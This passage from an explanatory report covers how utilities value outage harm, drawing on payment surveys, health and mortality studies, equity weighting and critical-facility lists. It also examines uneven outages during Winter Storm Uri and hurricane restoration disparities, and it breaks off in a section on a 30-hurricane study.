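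Brattle's team invited customers only by email, and the response rate was 3% among households in areas with competing retailers and 1.2% among businesses. Only 36 large businesses replied, so the team added data from another survey. It also reweighted the household answers to match the Texas population on income, electricity use, health needs and other features, which hardly changed the result. This suggests that differences in those features did not skew the result much, but people who ignore such emails may differ in other ways.

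### Who counts for more

On the ICE figures, a two-hour outage at one average organisation costs as much as the same outage at 327 average homes. Much of that gap is real, since a factory can lose wages, materials and orders all at once. But the two figures measure different things, because organisations state their whole loss, whether or not they could have paid to prevent it, while households state what they would pay to avoid the outage, which depends on how much money they have.

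Ability to pay also affects how much different households would pay to avoid an outage. With other characteristics held at their averages, Larsen and colleagues estimate that a household earning under $50,000 a year would pay $49.31 to avoid a 24-hour outage, and one earning over $150,000 would pay $63.77. That is 29% more from people with at least three times the income, a much smaller imbalance than the one between homes and organisations. A utility can remove this imbalance by applying a single household average everywhere, but if it enters each neighbourhood's income into the calculator, poorer areas get a lower value.

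The figures for medical need are harder to defend as priority weights. Households in which someone has a condition that an outage could worsen would pay $61.09 to avoid 24 hours without power, compared with $53.78 for other households, a difference of about 30 cents an hour. The category is broad, covering refrigerated medicine as well as supplemental oxygen, so the figure for device users alone might be higher. Even so, the full $61.09 is only about $2.55 an hour, roughly a hundredth of the lowest threshold in the three-job example. A controller that used that hourly figure as the price of a device-user hour would restore line C, with its 12 device users, last.

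In Texas, households with health needs would pay more than others to avoid a short outage, but the difference disappears as the outage gets longer. Tight budgets are a more likely explanation than medical need becoming less important over time. In *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*, 57% of respondents who lived with a medical device user had a lower household income, compared with 36% of the others.

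The survey design also limits the answers. The highest price that any household saw in the ICE survey was $120 for a 24-hour outage, so the survey could not distinguish households that would pay slightly more than that from those that would pay far more. Averages also obscure the effect of repeated outages. Households that had lost power in the past year would pay $56.85 to avoid a 24-hour outage, compared with $46.08 for those that had not. If a restoration order repeatedly leaves the same street until last, the average will probably understate the harm there.

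Both surveys are weakest on long outages. Larsen and colleagues did not design theirs for outages of more than 24 hours, or tell respondents whether their neighbours, shops and pharmacies had also lost power. The Texas survey covered longer winter outages and found that the average household would pay $43.60 to avoid three days without power, which is less than many hotels charge for one night. Brattle warns against using its one-day and three-day values directly to plan for such emergencies, partly because few people have experienced them.

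### Illness and death

Health studies compare what happened during outages with what would probably have happened otherwise. *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations* (McBrien, Mork and colleagues, 2026) used 2018 hospital records to study more than 23 million Americans aged 65 and over. It compared hospital admissions for days when at least 1% of a county's customers had no power for eight hours or more with admissions for other days in the same county, on the same weekday and in the same month, adjusting for temperature, rain and wind.

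Emergency admissions for heart and circulatory disease were 2.0% higher the day after an outage, and those for respiratory disease were 2.5% higher on the day itself. These increases look small partly because an "outage day" could be one when only 1% of a county's customers were without power. When at least 5% were without power, the increases were 3.1% and 6.7%. McBrien and colleagues estimate that outages led to about 2,400 heart-related and 1,800 respiratory admissions a year in the population they studied, if no other bias affects the results.

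The same study unexpectedly found that respiratory admissions rose less in counties where more people used medical equipment at home. McBrien and colleagues suggest that device users may be better prepared, or that some may die before reaching hospital. The count also includes wheelchairs and beds, whose users face less immediate danger than someone on a ventilator. County averages can't distinguish between these explanations, so the result is weak evidence that device users are safe.

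Accounts from Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017 suggest that some outage deaths may have gone uncounted. In interviews for *The impact of Hurricane Maria on individuals living with non-communicable disease*, one mayor recalled nine or ten people in the community who depended on equipment and eventually died. A municipal employee elsewhere said that many bedridden people had died at home and that nobody had recorded the lack of electricity as a cause. These recollections can't provide a death rate, but official records would miss such cases. Utilities also may not know where device users live. In the New York survey, only 40% of respondents with a device user at home said that this person was registered with a utility for outage warnings.

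McBrien and colleagues found that outages were associated with a larger rise in heart-related admissions on unusually hot days. Cold days brought no extra rise, and the effect on respiratory admissions was slightly weaker. The study could not measure indoor temperatures, so it doesn't show that cold homes are harmless.

*Patients' views of the healthcare services during power outages* summarises a Florida study after Hurricane Irma that compared 27,892 nursing home residents who lost power with 26,203 who did not. Illness and death were more common among those who lost power, and the researchers suspected that excessive heat was the cause.

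*Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* (Downer, Holland and colleagues, 2025) followed 45,439 long-stay nursing home residents in Texas through the freeze of February 2021. Deaths were already falling as COVID-19 vaccines arrived, so the study compared how much they fell in homes with and without outages. Weekly mortality dropped by 0.28 percentage points in homes that kept power and water, but by only 0.15 points in homes that lost either. The difference of 0.13 points would mean about 11 extra deaths a week among the 8,521 residents of the affected homes.

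Losing power alone made no statistically significant difference, while losing both power and water was associated with a difference of 0.60 points. A restoration program that values a nursing home's electricity supply separately from the local water plant's could therefore miss much of the danger. The comparison leaves out the week of the storm and the week after it, so it does not cover immediate deaths.

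Some outage deaths are caused by what people use in place of the lost power. Generators, grills and fuel heaters can fill a home with carbon monoxide, and candles can start fires. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, attribute four of the eight officially reported deaths in that blackout to such causes.

Official counts include only the deaths that someone has linked to the outage. For the Iberian blackout, Konstantinoudis and Riou instead compared all deaths with the number expected without the blackout, which they predicted from daily deaths from 2010 to 2024. They estimate that 167 more people than expected died in Spain on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, with a wide 95% interval of 28 to 300. The official count was seven. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power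 outage* reports similar results from Spain's own monitoring system, with 84 excess deaths on the day after the blackout and 83 on the day after that.

Over the full week, however, Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess deaths in Spain. Some very frail people may have died only a few days early, or the extra days may have added too much noise to detect the effect. In Portugal, the researchers found no clear overall increase over any period they examined.

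Other blackouts have had larger effects. About 90 more people died than expected during the August 2003 blackout in New York City, an increase of 28%, according to *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*. Researchers suspected that stopped lifts, slow ambulances, closed pharmacies and heat contributed. For the Tokyo area, Konstantinoudis and Riou cite an 11% rise in deaths after a typhoon blackout in 2019, but *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* reports little effect on mortality. The number of deaths probably depends too much on the weather, the length of the outage and the state of local services for one figure of deaths per hour to fit every event.

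### Deprivation cost

Disaster relief planners have a measure called deprivation cost, which is the monetary value of the suffering caused by going without something for a given time. The cost follows a curve that rises faster than time, so long waits get more weight. The planner records how long each place has been without service, reads its cost off the curve, and adds up the costs.

Suppose a street's deprivation cost is the square of the number of hours it waits, and two streets have equal populations. Plan A restores one street after 2 hours and the other after 10. Plan B restores them after 6 and 7 hours. Plan A has the lower total wait, at 12 hours against 13, but its deprivation cost is higher, at 4 + 100 = 104 against 36 + 49 = 85. This is because each additional hour adds more than the last, from 1 unit for the first hour to 19 for the tenth.

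In the payment surveys, by contrast, households would pay less to avoid each additional hour as an outage goes on. In Texas, they would pay $7.03 to avoid the first hour, but extending an outage from one day to three raises the amount by only about 27 cents an hour. One reason may be that people expect to leave. Most households in the ICE survey said they would move temporarily if an outage lasted more than 24 hours. People who can't leave, because of illness or lack of money, may find each day worse than the last.

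McBrien and colleagues found that a straight line fitted the hospital data better than either curve, with each hour of outage adding about 0.1% to the next day's admissions. Their measure covers a county over a single day, so it can't show what happens to one person over a week. The choice of curve for long outages is therefore still largely a judgement.

### Social burden

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, developed a measure of how hard it is for people to reach what they need. For each service, such as food, medicine or fuel, the planner estimates the effort of getting to places that offer it and still have power. The planner divides this effort by the household's means, often represented by the neighbourhood's typical income, to get the burden for that service, then adds up the burdens across services.

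In a hypothetical case, people in neighbourhood P travel 8 miles in total to reach a working grocery and pharmacy, and their typical income is $30,000. In neighbourhood Q, they travel 12 miles and the typical income is $90,000. The burden is the distance divided by income in thousands of dollars, which is 8 ÷ 30 = 0.27 in P and 12 ÷ 90 = 0.13 in Q. Restoring a shop that saves P's residents 4 miles lowers their burden by 0.13, while restoring one that saves Q's residents 8 miles lowers theirs by 0.09. If the populations are equal, P's shop would be restored first.

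Unlike household surveys, this measure accounts for how a working supermarket helps people whose own homes are still dark. It works less well for people who rely on medical devices, because a powered shop nearby doesn't run a ventilator at home. Burden isn't expressed in money, so a planner who wants to weigh it against business losses still has to decide how much money a unit of burden is worth.

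### Well-being loss and income weights

Well-being loss measures harm in money but gives more weight to a dollar lost by a poor person. The usual argument is that a rich household that loses $50 may give up a restaurant meal, while a poor one may give up a week's groceries. The University of Texas at Austin's *New Resilience Approach Offers Way to Achieve a More Equitable Power Grid* describes a model that uses this idea to choose which substations to protect from floods and where to shed load. The researchers tested it on 25 simulated floods and an artificial version of the Texas grid.

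A simple version multiplies each household's loss by this weight:

weight = (reference income ÷ household income)^η

The exponent η (eta) sets how quickly the value of a dollar falls as income rises. A dollar counts the same for every household when η is zero, and twice as much to a household with half the income when η is one. The following example compares two households with incomes of $30,000 and $180,000, using a reference income of $90,000 and the ICE figures for a 24-hour outage.

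| η | Poorer household | Richer household | Poorer ÷ richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $49 | $64 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | $85 | $45 | 1.9 |
| 1 | $148 | $32 | 4.6 |
| 2 | $444 | $16 | 28 |

Without weighting, the richer household's outage counts as the greater harm. Any η above about 0.14 reverses this, so even a mild belief that money matters more to the poor changes which home comes first. The size of the poorer household's lead depends heavily on η. If the richer household shared a feeder with three others like it, that feeder would rank ahead of the single poorer home at an η of 0.5 but not at an η of 1.

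### The case for plain dollars

Many economists would leave the dollars unweighted and deal with fairness separately. Suppose that restoring a factory first saves its owner $10,000 and costs the households on another street $2,000. The factory could pay those households $3,000, and everyone would be better off than if the street had gone first. Taxes, benefits and bill credits can also help poor families all year, whereas an earlier place in the repair queue helps them only after a storm. The table above also shows how much the results depend on η, a number that a utility engineer has no obvious authority to choose.

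The argument about authority is strong, but it also applies to plain dollars, because setting η to zero is a choice too, and it makes the existing distribution of income part of the ranking. The argument about compensation works only if someone pays. Hartley, Medlock and Hung report in *The Texas Deep Freeze of February 2021* that during Winter Storm Uri, large customers with contracts to reduce their demand received very high payments, while smaller customers had involuntary blackouts without compensation. They note that such contracts usually work without controversy and advise care before changing them. The contracts show that paying people to go without power is practical if the terms are set beforehand, but the households had no such terms.

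A utility could narrow that gap by promising a fixed credit for each hour a customer waits. This would make it easier to defend using unweighted dollars to measure spoiled food and lost working hours. A credit would do little for someone whose medical device runs out of battery, which is a reason to protect people in immediate medical danger through a separate constraint, whatever value of lost load the program uses for everyone else.

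## What happens when critical facilities come first?

Utilities already use a protective constraint, but it mostly covers buildings rather than people at home. They try not to cut power to the hospitals, water plants and fire stations on their lists of critical facilities. There are good reasons for this rule, but it can go wrong, as it did in February 2021 during the largest deliberate load shedding in US history.

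### Why one building can outweigh a neighbourhood

A pumping station has a single meter, but thousands of homes may lose water when it stops. Neither a customer count nor the station's estimate of its own losses includes the harm to those homes. Suppose two broken feeders each take two hours to repair. One serves 2,000 homes, and the other serves 800 customers, including a pumping station that supplies water to 20,000 homes elsewhere. Counting customers puts the larger feeder first. But if an hour without water does a home more than 6% as much harm as an hour without electricity, the pumping station's feeder should go first, because 6% of 20,000 is 1,200, the difference between the two customer counts.

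A hospital's weight also depends on people who live elsewhere, including some whose own homes have power. The weight should be lower if the hospital has a generator, since an outage does less harm while the fuel lasts.

Critical facilities also depend on each other. Hospitals need water, and water plants need electricity. Many power stations burn gas that reaches them through electrically driven equipment. Phone networks need electricity, and control rooms need communications to operate switches remotely. During the Texas storm, the city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations. Among Texas nursing homes, evidence of extra deaths in the following weeks was clearest in those that had lost both power and water.

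### Winter Storm Uri

Arctic air reached Texas and its neighbours in the second week of February 2021. The official account is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*, NERC's report of its joint inquiry with the federal regulator, FERC. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and illnesses worsened by the cold. Broken pipes and low water pressure led authorities to tell more than 14 million people to boil their water.

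Demand on the Texas grid reached a winter record of 69,871 MW on the evening of 14 February, while power stations were failing in the cold. Soon after midnight the grid's frequency, which should stay close to 60 Hz, began to fall. At 1:20 a.m. ERCOT, the grid operator, ordered utilities to shed 1,000 MW of demand, and then another 1,000 MW, but more power stations failed. If the frequency had stayed below the danger level for nine minutes, automatic protection would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation, which could have blacked out the entire grid. Operators raised it above that level after more than four minutes. By 7 p.m. the ordered cuts had reached 20,000 MW, and load shedding continued for nearly three days.

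Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the losses to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion. They also used the value of lost load to estimate losses of $4.3 billion, assuming $6,733 per MWh for businesses and $117.60 for households. The household figure is about 12 cents per kWh, roughly a tenth of the lowest household value in ERCOT's later survey. The lower total was enough for the economists' purpose of showing that preparing power stations for the cold was worth up to $430 million a year. But the per-MWh values behind it would be a poor basis for deciding whom to cut off, because they value a business's electricity at 57 times a freezing household's.

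### The gas sites missing from the lists

Gas-fired plants made up about half of ERCOT's generating fleet. Much of the equipment that extracts and processes their fuel runs on electricity from the same grid, so load shedding can make a shortage worse:

1. The grid operator orders cuts because there is too little generation.
2. A utility switches off a feeder that serves a gas processing plant.
3. Less gas reaches the power stations, and some of them reduce output or stop.
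4. The operator has to order more cuts.

A hypothetical example shows how this can add up. Suppose that gas equipment accounts for 1% of the load that utilities cut, and that each megawatt of this equipment supplies fuel for 20 MW of generation. Cutting 1,000 MW then removes 200 MW of generation, so the shortage shrinks by only 800 MW. To close a gap of 1,000 MW, the operator must cut 1,250 MW. The general formula is:

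load to cut = shortage ÷ (1 − g × k)

Here g is the share of the cut load that belongs to gas equipment, and k is the number of megawatts of generation that depend on each megawatt of that equipment's load. If g × k reaches 1, cutting more load with the same share of gas equipment doesn't reduce the shortage.

Utilities could have avoided this by leaving gas sites connected, but they didn't know where most of the sites were. *Texas grapples with gas, grid failure behind winter blackout*, a news report republished by the Cynthia and George Mitchell Foundation, gives the numbers three utilities disclosed to the state's Public Utility Commission in July 2021.

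| Utility | Critical gas sites known before the storm | Critical gas sites identified afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Oncor | 35 | 795 |
| AEP Texas | 11 | 171 |
| Texas-New Mexico Power | 2 | 177 |

An Oncor executive told the commission that gas companies had not listed all their critical sites and were not required to. The president of the Texas Oil and Gas Association blamed poor communication from ERCOT and the registration form, which carried a note that it was not meant for "field services". According to NERC, gas producers usually count as field services, so a producer who read the note might have had good reason not to fill in the form. Different state agencies regulated gas and electricity, and neither agency had made sure the lists were complete.

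Some gas companies had even agreed to lose power in an emergency, under an ERCOT programme that pays certain customers to reduce demand when electricity runs short. King, Rhodes and colleagues (2021), in *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts*, found that about 67 meters in this programme belonged to the fuel supply chain for power stations. In separate data, which may cover some of the same sites, they found at least five locations in the programme whose operators later identified them to utilities as critical gas infrastructure.

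It is harder to tell how much difference the missing sites made. The federal inquiry gives two figures, 21.5% and 23.5%, for the share of the fall in gas production during the storm that was caused by loss of power. Frozen equipment and other direct effects of the weather caused 58%. Both figures for lost power also include sites that lost power because the storm had damaged their lines, and the investigators could not separate these from deliberate cuts.

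The timing suggests that load shedding played a limited part. Of the gas-fired generating units that had trouble getting fuel, 60% had failed or reduced output by 14 February, before any load shedding. Loss of power accounted for 18.1% of the fall in gas production that day and 21.6% on 17 February, the worst day. King and colleagues also found that output from a sample of 27 gas processing plants began to fall before the blackouts, although it fell much faster afterwards.

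Many power stations also froze, and their own equipment problems would have caused a severe shortage even with a normal gas supply. A complete list would therefore probably have made the blackouts smaller or shorter, but would not have prevented them.

### Why the blackouts stopped rotating

A utility that can only switch whole feeders has to leave on every feeder that serves a protected site. Adding hundreds of gas sites to the lists therefore leaves fewer feeders to share the cuts, so customers on those feeders bear more of the outages.

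Oncor's plan was to rotate outages every 15 to 30 minutes. If a utility rotates them evenly, the time that each unprotected customer spends without power is:

share of time without power = share of load to cut ÷ share of load available to cut

At their highest, the ordered cuts were about 28% of ERCOT's peak load. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical utility that must cut the same share.

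| Load the utility must leave on | Time without power for everyone else |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| 25% | 37% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 72% | 100% |

In the last row, rotation is impossible because switching anyone back on would require cutting off a protected feeder. The same customers stay without power until supply recovers.

Besides the feeders serving hospitals and water plants, utilities had to leave others on to protect the grid itself. ERCOT requires utilities to keep at least 25% of load on feeders that disconnect automatically if frequency falls too far. This is a last defence against a total blackout, and it works only if those feeders are still on when frequency falls. With that 25% excluded, rotation in the example stops once feeders with critical facilities carry another 47% of load.

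As utilities switched off other feeders, the reserve feeders also carried a growing share of the remaining load, sometimes more than 60% at one utility. Some homes kept their power because they were on a reserve feeder, even if they were nowhere near a hospital. NERC suggests that utilities tell customers about protected feeders, so that people who have been without power for hours can understand why lights are on nearby.

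King and colleagues report that utilities did switch off part of the reserve, more than 1,000 circuits equipped for automatic disconnection. This spread the outages more widely but weakened the protection against a total grid collapse. NERC accepts such cuts only as a last resort and recommends starting with the feeders set to disconnect at the lowest frequency, because they are the least likely to be needed.

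### Bright towers in Austin

People in East Austin could see the lights of downtown while their own homes were dark. For *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts*, Skibell and Lee (2021) obtained ZIP-code figures from Austin Energy, the city's utility. The figures cover the morning of 16 February, which Austin Energy called the peak of the crisis.

| Area | Customers without power |
|---|---|
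| Downtown | 8% |
| Two East Austin ZIP codes | 62% to 77% |
| Whole city | 43% |

The two East Austin areas have historically been home to low-income Black and Latino residents. Austin Energy said it had protected circuits serving hospitals, emergency call centres and similar sites, and that some areas had no such sites. Alison Silverstein, an energy consultant, pointed out that ordinary customers on a protected circuit also keep their power, and that circuits without critical sites tend to serve more low-income residents. In 1928 Austin's council formalised segregation by creating a "Negro District" east of downtown, and local officials told Skibell and Lee that the shortage of critical infrastructure there is a legacy of that policy. Prioritising circuits with hospitals can therefore disadvantage neighbourhoods where past decisions left few of them, even when the rule itself is neutral.

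Across the whole city, however, Skibell and Lee found no statistically significant link between income and the share of customers without power. In some areas, including wealthy suburbs on the city's southern edges, between 89% and 100% of customers lost power. More than half of customers were also without power in some ZIP codes that contained a hospital. A circuit can cross ZIP-code boundaries, and a large ZIP code can have both protected and unprotected circuits.

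The figures cover only one morning, so they can't show whose power was out for one day and whose was out for four. Comparisons with other cities are difficult because the utilities serving Houston and San Antonio declined to release neighbourhood figures. Oncor's chief executive told lawmakers that outages had been roughly even between the historically Black south side of Dallas and the historically white north side, but the company had no breakdown by ZIP code.

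### The view from a satellite

For a statewide picture, researchers turned to images of lights at night. Zeal Shah and colleagues (2023), in *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, used a satellite that passes over Texas once a night and measures brightness in squares about 450 metres wide. For each populated square they calculated:

z = (brightness during the storm − usual brightness) ÷ usual variation in brightness

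The storm figure is the average of the usable nights from 15 to 18 February, and the usual figures come from the previous 13 months. The team discarded cloudy images and nights with bright moonlight, and corrected for snow, which reflected so much light that Texas looked twice as bright as normal. It counted a square as having an outage if z was −1.6 or lower, the threshold that best matched utilities' outage counts by county. It then combined the squares into census block groups, which in Texas usually have fewer than 2,000 residents.

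The satellite method performed well in cities. Its estimates for Austin's ZIP codes had a correlation of 0.94 with the utility's figures. In Houston, a company with more than 10,000 voltage sensors had mapped outages in cells of one square kilometre. The satellite method detected 73% of the cells with an outage on that map, and 89% of the cells it marked as dark had one. It worked less well in thinly populated areas, where there is little light even when the power is on. It could also wrongly record an outage in a neighbourhood whose residents had left.

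Zeal Shah and colleagues found that areas with large minority populations were 1.5 to 3 times as likely to lose power as predominantly white ones. When they sorted block groups into fifths by minority share, about 33% of people in the highest fifth had an outage, compared with 18% to 19% in the lowest. Income made almost no difference in a simple comparison, but higher income was associated with more outages in a statistical model that also accounted for race, location and other features. The wealthiest areas with large minority populations had a predicted outage risk of 70% to 80%, compared with 30% to 35% for the wealthiest mostly white areas. In poor areas, race made little difference to the predicted risk.

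These results revise an estimate the team published soon after the storm. UMass Amherst's *Frozen Out* put the chance of an outage at 47% in areas with a high minority share and 11% in predominantly white areas, and reported no strong link with income. The later analysis found a smaller but still large racial gap and a positive link with income. Because both estimates come from the same team, the later one should replace the earlier one rather than count as a second, independent finding.

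The study also tested Austin Energy's explanation. A block group with a hospital, police or fire station, or water facility had 16% lower odds of an outage than one without. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if the risk without such a facility is 30%, the risk with one is about 26.5%. UMass Amherst had also reported a difference of only a few percentage points.

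That 16% reduction in the odds is too small to explain the racial gap. Even if every block group in the whitest fifth had a critical facility and none in the highest-minority fifth did, the odds in the highest-minority fifth would be only 1.19 times those in the whitest. Based on the outage shares that Zeal Shah and colleagues report, they were more than twice as high.

The neighbour effect may still be larger than 16%, because the study records whether a facility is in a block group, not whether homes there share its feeder. A hospital may protect homes on its feeder several streets away but not those across the road. Mixing these homes would make the measured effect smaller than the real one. But block groups with a fire station were often without power anyway, so planners can't assume that a nearby facility keeps the power on in a neighbourhood.

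The estimated effect of race changed considerably when Zeal Shah and colleagues compared areas within the same county, so part of the statewide gap comes from which counties lost the most power. The researchers make no claim about the cause, and older lines, storm damage or utilities' choices could also have contributed.

The evidence on income is mixed. *Community-scale Big Data Reveals Disparate Impacts of the Texas Winter Storm* (2021) used digital traces and crowdsourced data from Harris County, which includes much of Houston, and found wider and longer outages among low-income and minority groups. That conflicts with the statewide satellite result on income, perhaps because the two studies cover different places and measure outages differently. The evidence on race is stronger because the two studies agree, although a University of Houston survey found a much smaller gap, with 72% of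 Latino and African American respondents losing power compared with 66% of white respondents.

### Smaller sections, meters, rotation and backup

Splitting feeders into smaller sections would let a utility protect a hospital without protecting everyone else on the same feeder. Suppose a utility has ten feeders carrying 8 MW each, six of them with a critical facility, and must cut 24 MW. For simplicity, it holds no feeders in reserve.

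If the utility can switch only whole feeders, the entire cut falls on the four without a critical facility. Those feeders carry 32 MW, and their customers are without power 75% of the time, while everyone on the other six feeders keeps power. If remote-controlled switches divide each feeder into four equal sections, and each critical facility needs only one section, the utility protects 12 MW and rotates the cuts among the other 68 MW. Each customer in that group is without power about 35% of the time.

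The gain from smaller sections depends on where the facility is. Power has to pass through the nearer sections to reach a hospital at the far end of a feeder, so the utility may be able to switch off only the side branches. Even so, smaller sections directly address the cause of the neighbour effect. NERC recommends that utilities consider remote-controlled switches for this purpose, and *Never Again*, a report by former Texas utility commissioners, also calls for smaller circuits. A utility could start with feeders where a small critical site protects a large amount of ordinary load.

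Smart meters could go further and switch homes individually, but in 2021 Joshua Rhodes, a grid researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told Skibell and Lee that the system behind the meters could handle only a couple of thousand requests a day. At 2,000 a day, disconnecting a million homes would take 500 days, and rotating the outages would also require reconnecting them. Meter readings can still help. NERC suggests using them to find large loads that a utility could cut with little harm, such as a factory that has closed for the storm.

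Better software could also track how long each feeder has been off and rotate outages automatically, so operators wouldn't have to do it by hand during a crisis. But software can't rotate outages if every remaining feeder is protected. Long outages also make rotation harder, which is a reason to begin it early. When power returns after a long outage, heaters and other appliances all start at once, and the feeder may draw much more than its normal peak. Reconnecting one neighbourhood can therefore require cutting off more than one other.

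Backup power at a critical facility also helps its neighbours. A water plant with a working generator can go without grid power for a turn, so its feeder can join the rotating outages. According to The Texas Tribune (2021), *Never Again*, a paper by former regulators, called for the state to require backup power at critical facilities.

Gas pipelines provide some evidence that backup power can make up for an incomplete list of critical sites. Of the 32 pipeline companies that supplied data to the federal inquiry, only ten had any sites listed as protected or critical. But all of them had generators or batteries at their major sites, and load shedding affected very few pipeline facilities.

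Other generators did worse. ERCOT had contracts with customers for about 300 MW of emergency backup generation, but they delivered less than half of it in the early hours of 15 February. Some ran out of fuel, since many sites store only enough for a few hours or days. A controller should therefore lower a facility's priority only if someone has recently tested its generator and checked its fuel, and should raise it again as the fuel runs down. Because a failed start could kill patients, it is safer to keep a hospital connected to the grid as well, and to use smaller sections so that its neighbours' load can be switched separately.

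### The patient at home

A person on a ventilator at home may be in as much danger as a patient in a hospital, but is less likely to have a protected electricity supply. The federal summary of restoration steps, for example, omits people who use medical devices at home. One reason for the difference is that a hospital has many patients behind one meter, while home device users are spread across feeders all over a city.

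Suppose one home in 200 has a device user, these homes are scattered at random, and each feeder serves 1,000 homes. The chance that a feeder has no device user is 0.995^1,000, or about 0.7%, so a utility that protected every feeder with a device user could cut power to almost none. If the utility could switch sections of 50 homes separately, about 78% of sections would have no device user, and it could rotate outages among them.

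The size of the feeder also affects how much power it takes to protect each person. Keeping one 8 MW feeder on for a hospital with 200 patients uses 0.04 MW per patient. Keeping a similar feeder on for a single device user at home uses 8 MW, 200 times as much. Most of this difference comes from switches that control whole feeders, and it would largely disappear if the utility could control each home separately. A planner who protects only the hospital therefore isn't necessarily treating the person at home as less important.

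Until then, a home battery or a place in a powered shelter may protect a device user with much less burden on everyone else. But the battery must outlast the outage, and icy roads can make a shelter unreachable. A short rotating outage that most homes could tolerate may also be safe for someone with a four-hour battery, but the multi-day outages of February 2021 would not have been.

All of these measures require the utility to know who needs help. The New York survey suggests that many device users have not registered even for outage warnings. The Texas gas companies had staff to handle paperwork and a financial interest in staying connected, but most of their critical sites were missing from the utilities' lists. A voluntary register is likely to miss an even larger share of people who are ill at home.

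## Have vulnerable residents waited longer after storms?

After a hurricane, utilities choose which broken lines to repair first, whereas during the Texas freeze they chose which feeders to switch off. Most studies find that poorer areas in the southeastern United States and Puerto Rico have waited longer to get power back. It is harder to tell how much of the extra wait comes from the restoration order rather than from heavier damage, older equipment or blocked roads.

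### Eight hurricanes, 588 counties

Ganz, Duan and Ji (2023), in *Socioeconomic vulnerability and differential impact of severe weather-induced power outages*, studied eight Atlantic hurricanes that cut power to more than 15 million customers in nine southeastern states between 2017 and 2020. For each of 588 counties, they measured the time from the peak of the outage until fewer than 5% of customers were without power.

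They compared these times with the Social Vulnerability Index, a US government score that ranks areas by features that make disasters harder to bear. The index has four themes: socioeconomic status (poverty, housing costs, education and health insurance), household characteristics such as age and disability, racial and ethnic minority status, and housing type and transport.

When about 3,000 customers in a county lost power, the outage lasted less than six hours in counties with below-average socioeconomic vulnerability and about 21 hours in the others. Storms may simply have hit the more vulnerable counties harder, so Ganz and colleagues adjusted for the peak number of customers without power, population, land area, wind speed, flood risk and the type of utility. They also accounted for differences between storms and between states, and for conditions in neighbouring counties.

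After these adjustments, a county ten percentile points higher in socioeconomic vulnerability had an expected outage 6.1% longer, or about 170 minutes on average. These increases compound, so a county at the 90th percentile had an expected outage about 34% longer than a similar county at the 40th.

The link remained when the researchers changed the minimum length of outage or left out counties with weaker winds. When they analyzed the eight storms separately, more vulnerable counties had longer outages in seven, but the link was statistically clear only for Michael and Sally. For Isaias, more vulnerable counties had shorter estimated outages.

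Race, ethnicity, housing type and household characteristics were not separately linked to outage length in the main model. Ganz and colleagues warn against reading these results as proof of no effect, because the estimates are imprecise. Among counties with winds of at least 34 knots, those with higher minority scores had shorter outages. The county data therefore provide much stronger evidence of a gap by income than of a gap by race.

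The evidence for Florida after Hurricane Irma in 2017 is weaker. Ganz and colleagues note that earlier research found some demographic factors predicted longer outages there, but only after other variables were dropped from the model. Their own estimate for Irma, which also covers parts of three other states, associates greater vulnerability with longer outages but is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

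The 5% cut-off also leaves out the people who wait longest. In a county with 50,000 customers, almost 2,500 could still be without power when the measurement ends.

### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017 and caused the longest blackout in US history. *Satellite-based assessment of electricity restoration efforts in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Román, Stokes and colleagues, 2019) followed the recovery for six months using night-time satellite images. The study converted lost brightness into days without electricity, so a neighbourhood with half its usual light for 60 days counts as having lost 30 days. The island-wide results had a correlation of 0.84 with the utility's own figures. The images mostly show street lighting, which often comes back later than power to schools, hospitals and businesses.

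Rural municipalities lost 131 days of service on average, and urban ones lost 115. Within almost every municipality, neighbourhoods with fewer homes per square kilometre waited longer, as expected under a rule that restores the most customers first. Households in areas that recovered in the first two months earned almost twice as much as those in areas that recovered later. The income gap was widest in the large cities.

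Román and colleagues suggest why poorer neighbourhoods could wait longer even if nobody considers income. Newer middle- and high-income developments often have underground lines and a single connection to the grid, so one repair can reconnect the whole development. Older and poorer neighbourhoods tend to have low-rise housing, overhead lines and several connection points. A dispatcher who ranks jobs by customers reconnected per hour would send crews to the newer developments first.

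In Camuy, Luquillo and Mayagüez, low-income residents live closer to the centre or in apartment buildings, so restoring dense areas first helped them. This reversal is some of the best evidence that density caused the income gap, because a bias against poor residents would probably have delayed them in these towns too. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Román and colleagues didn't adjust their income comparisons for the damage in each neighbourhood, and dense areas may also have been easier to repair.

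### Smaller areas and newer storms

Later research has covered more storms and smaller areas. Hurricane Beryl cut power to more than 2 million customers around Houston in July 2024. Li, Ma and Mostafavi (2025), in *Anatomy of a Historic Blackout*, combined fine-scale outage data with population density, distance from the storm's path, roads and land elevation. Areas with lower median incomes took longer to recover, even where conditions for repair seemed favourable.

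Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Social Costs of Power Outages and Restoration Disparities*, compared ZIP-code areas after Hurricanes Beryl in Texas, Ida in Louisiana, and Helene and Milton in Florida. They converted time without power into a measure of deprivation and found greater deprivation in lower-income areas. Restoration time was the strongest predictor of deprivation, partly because the measure is based on time without power. *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration* (2025) reports a similar disadvantage within Tallahassee after Hurricane Michael.

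*Hurricane power outage burden lands unequally* (Lim, Román-Palacios and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study by number of storms. It covers 30 hurricanes from 2012 to 2024, including Helene and Milton but not Beryl or Maria. The researchers used satellite images to compare census tracts, areas of a few thousand people, and adjusted for wind speed, distance from the storm's track and differences between storms. They counted a tract as having an outage if it was darker than usual by at least a set amount about three days after landfall. They measured how much of the lost light had returned by day 30.

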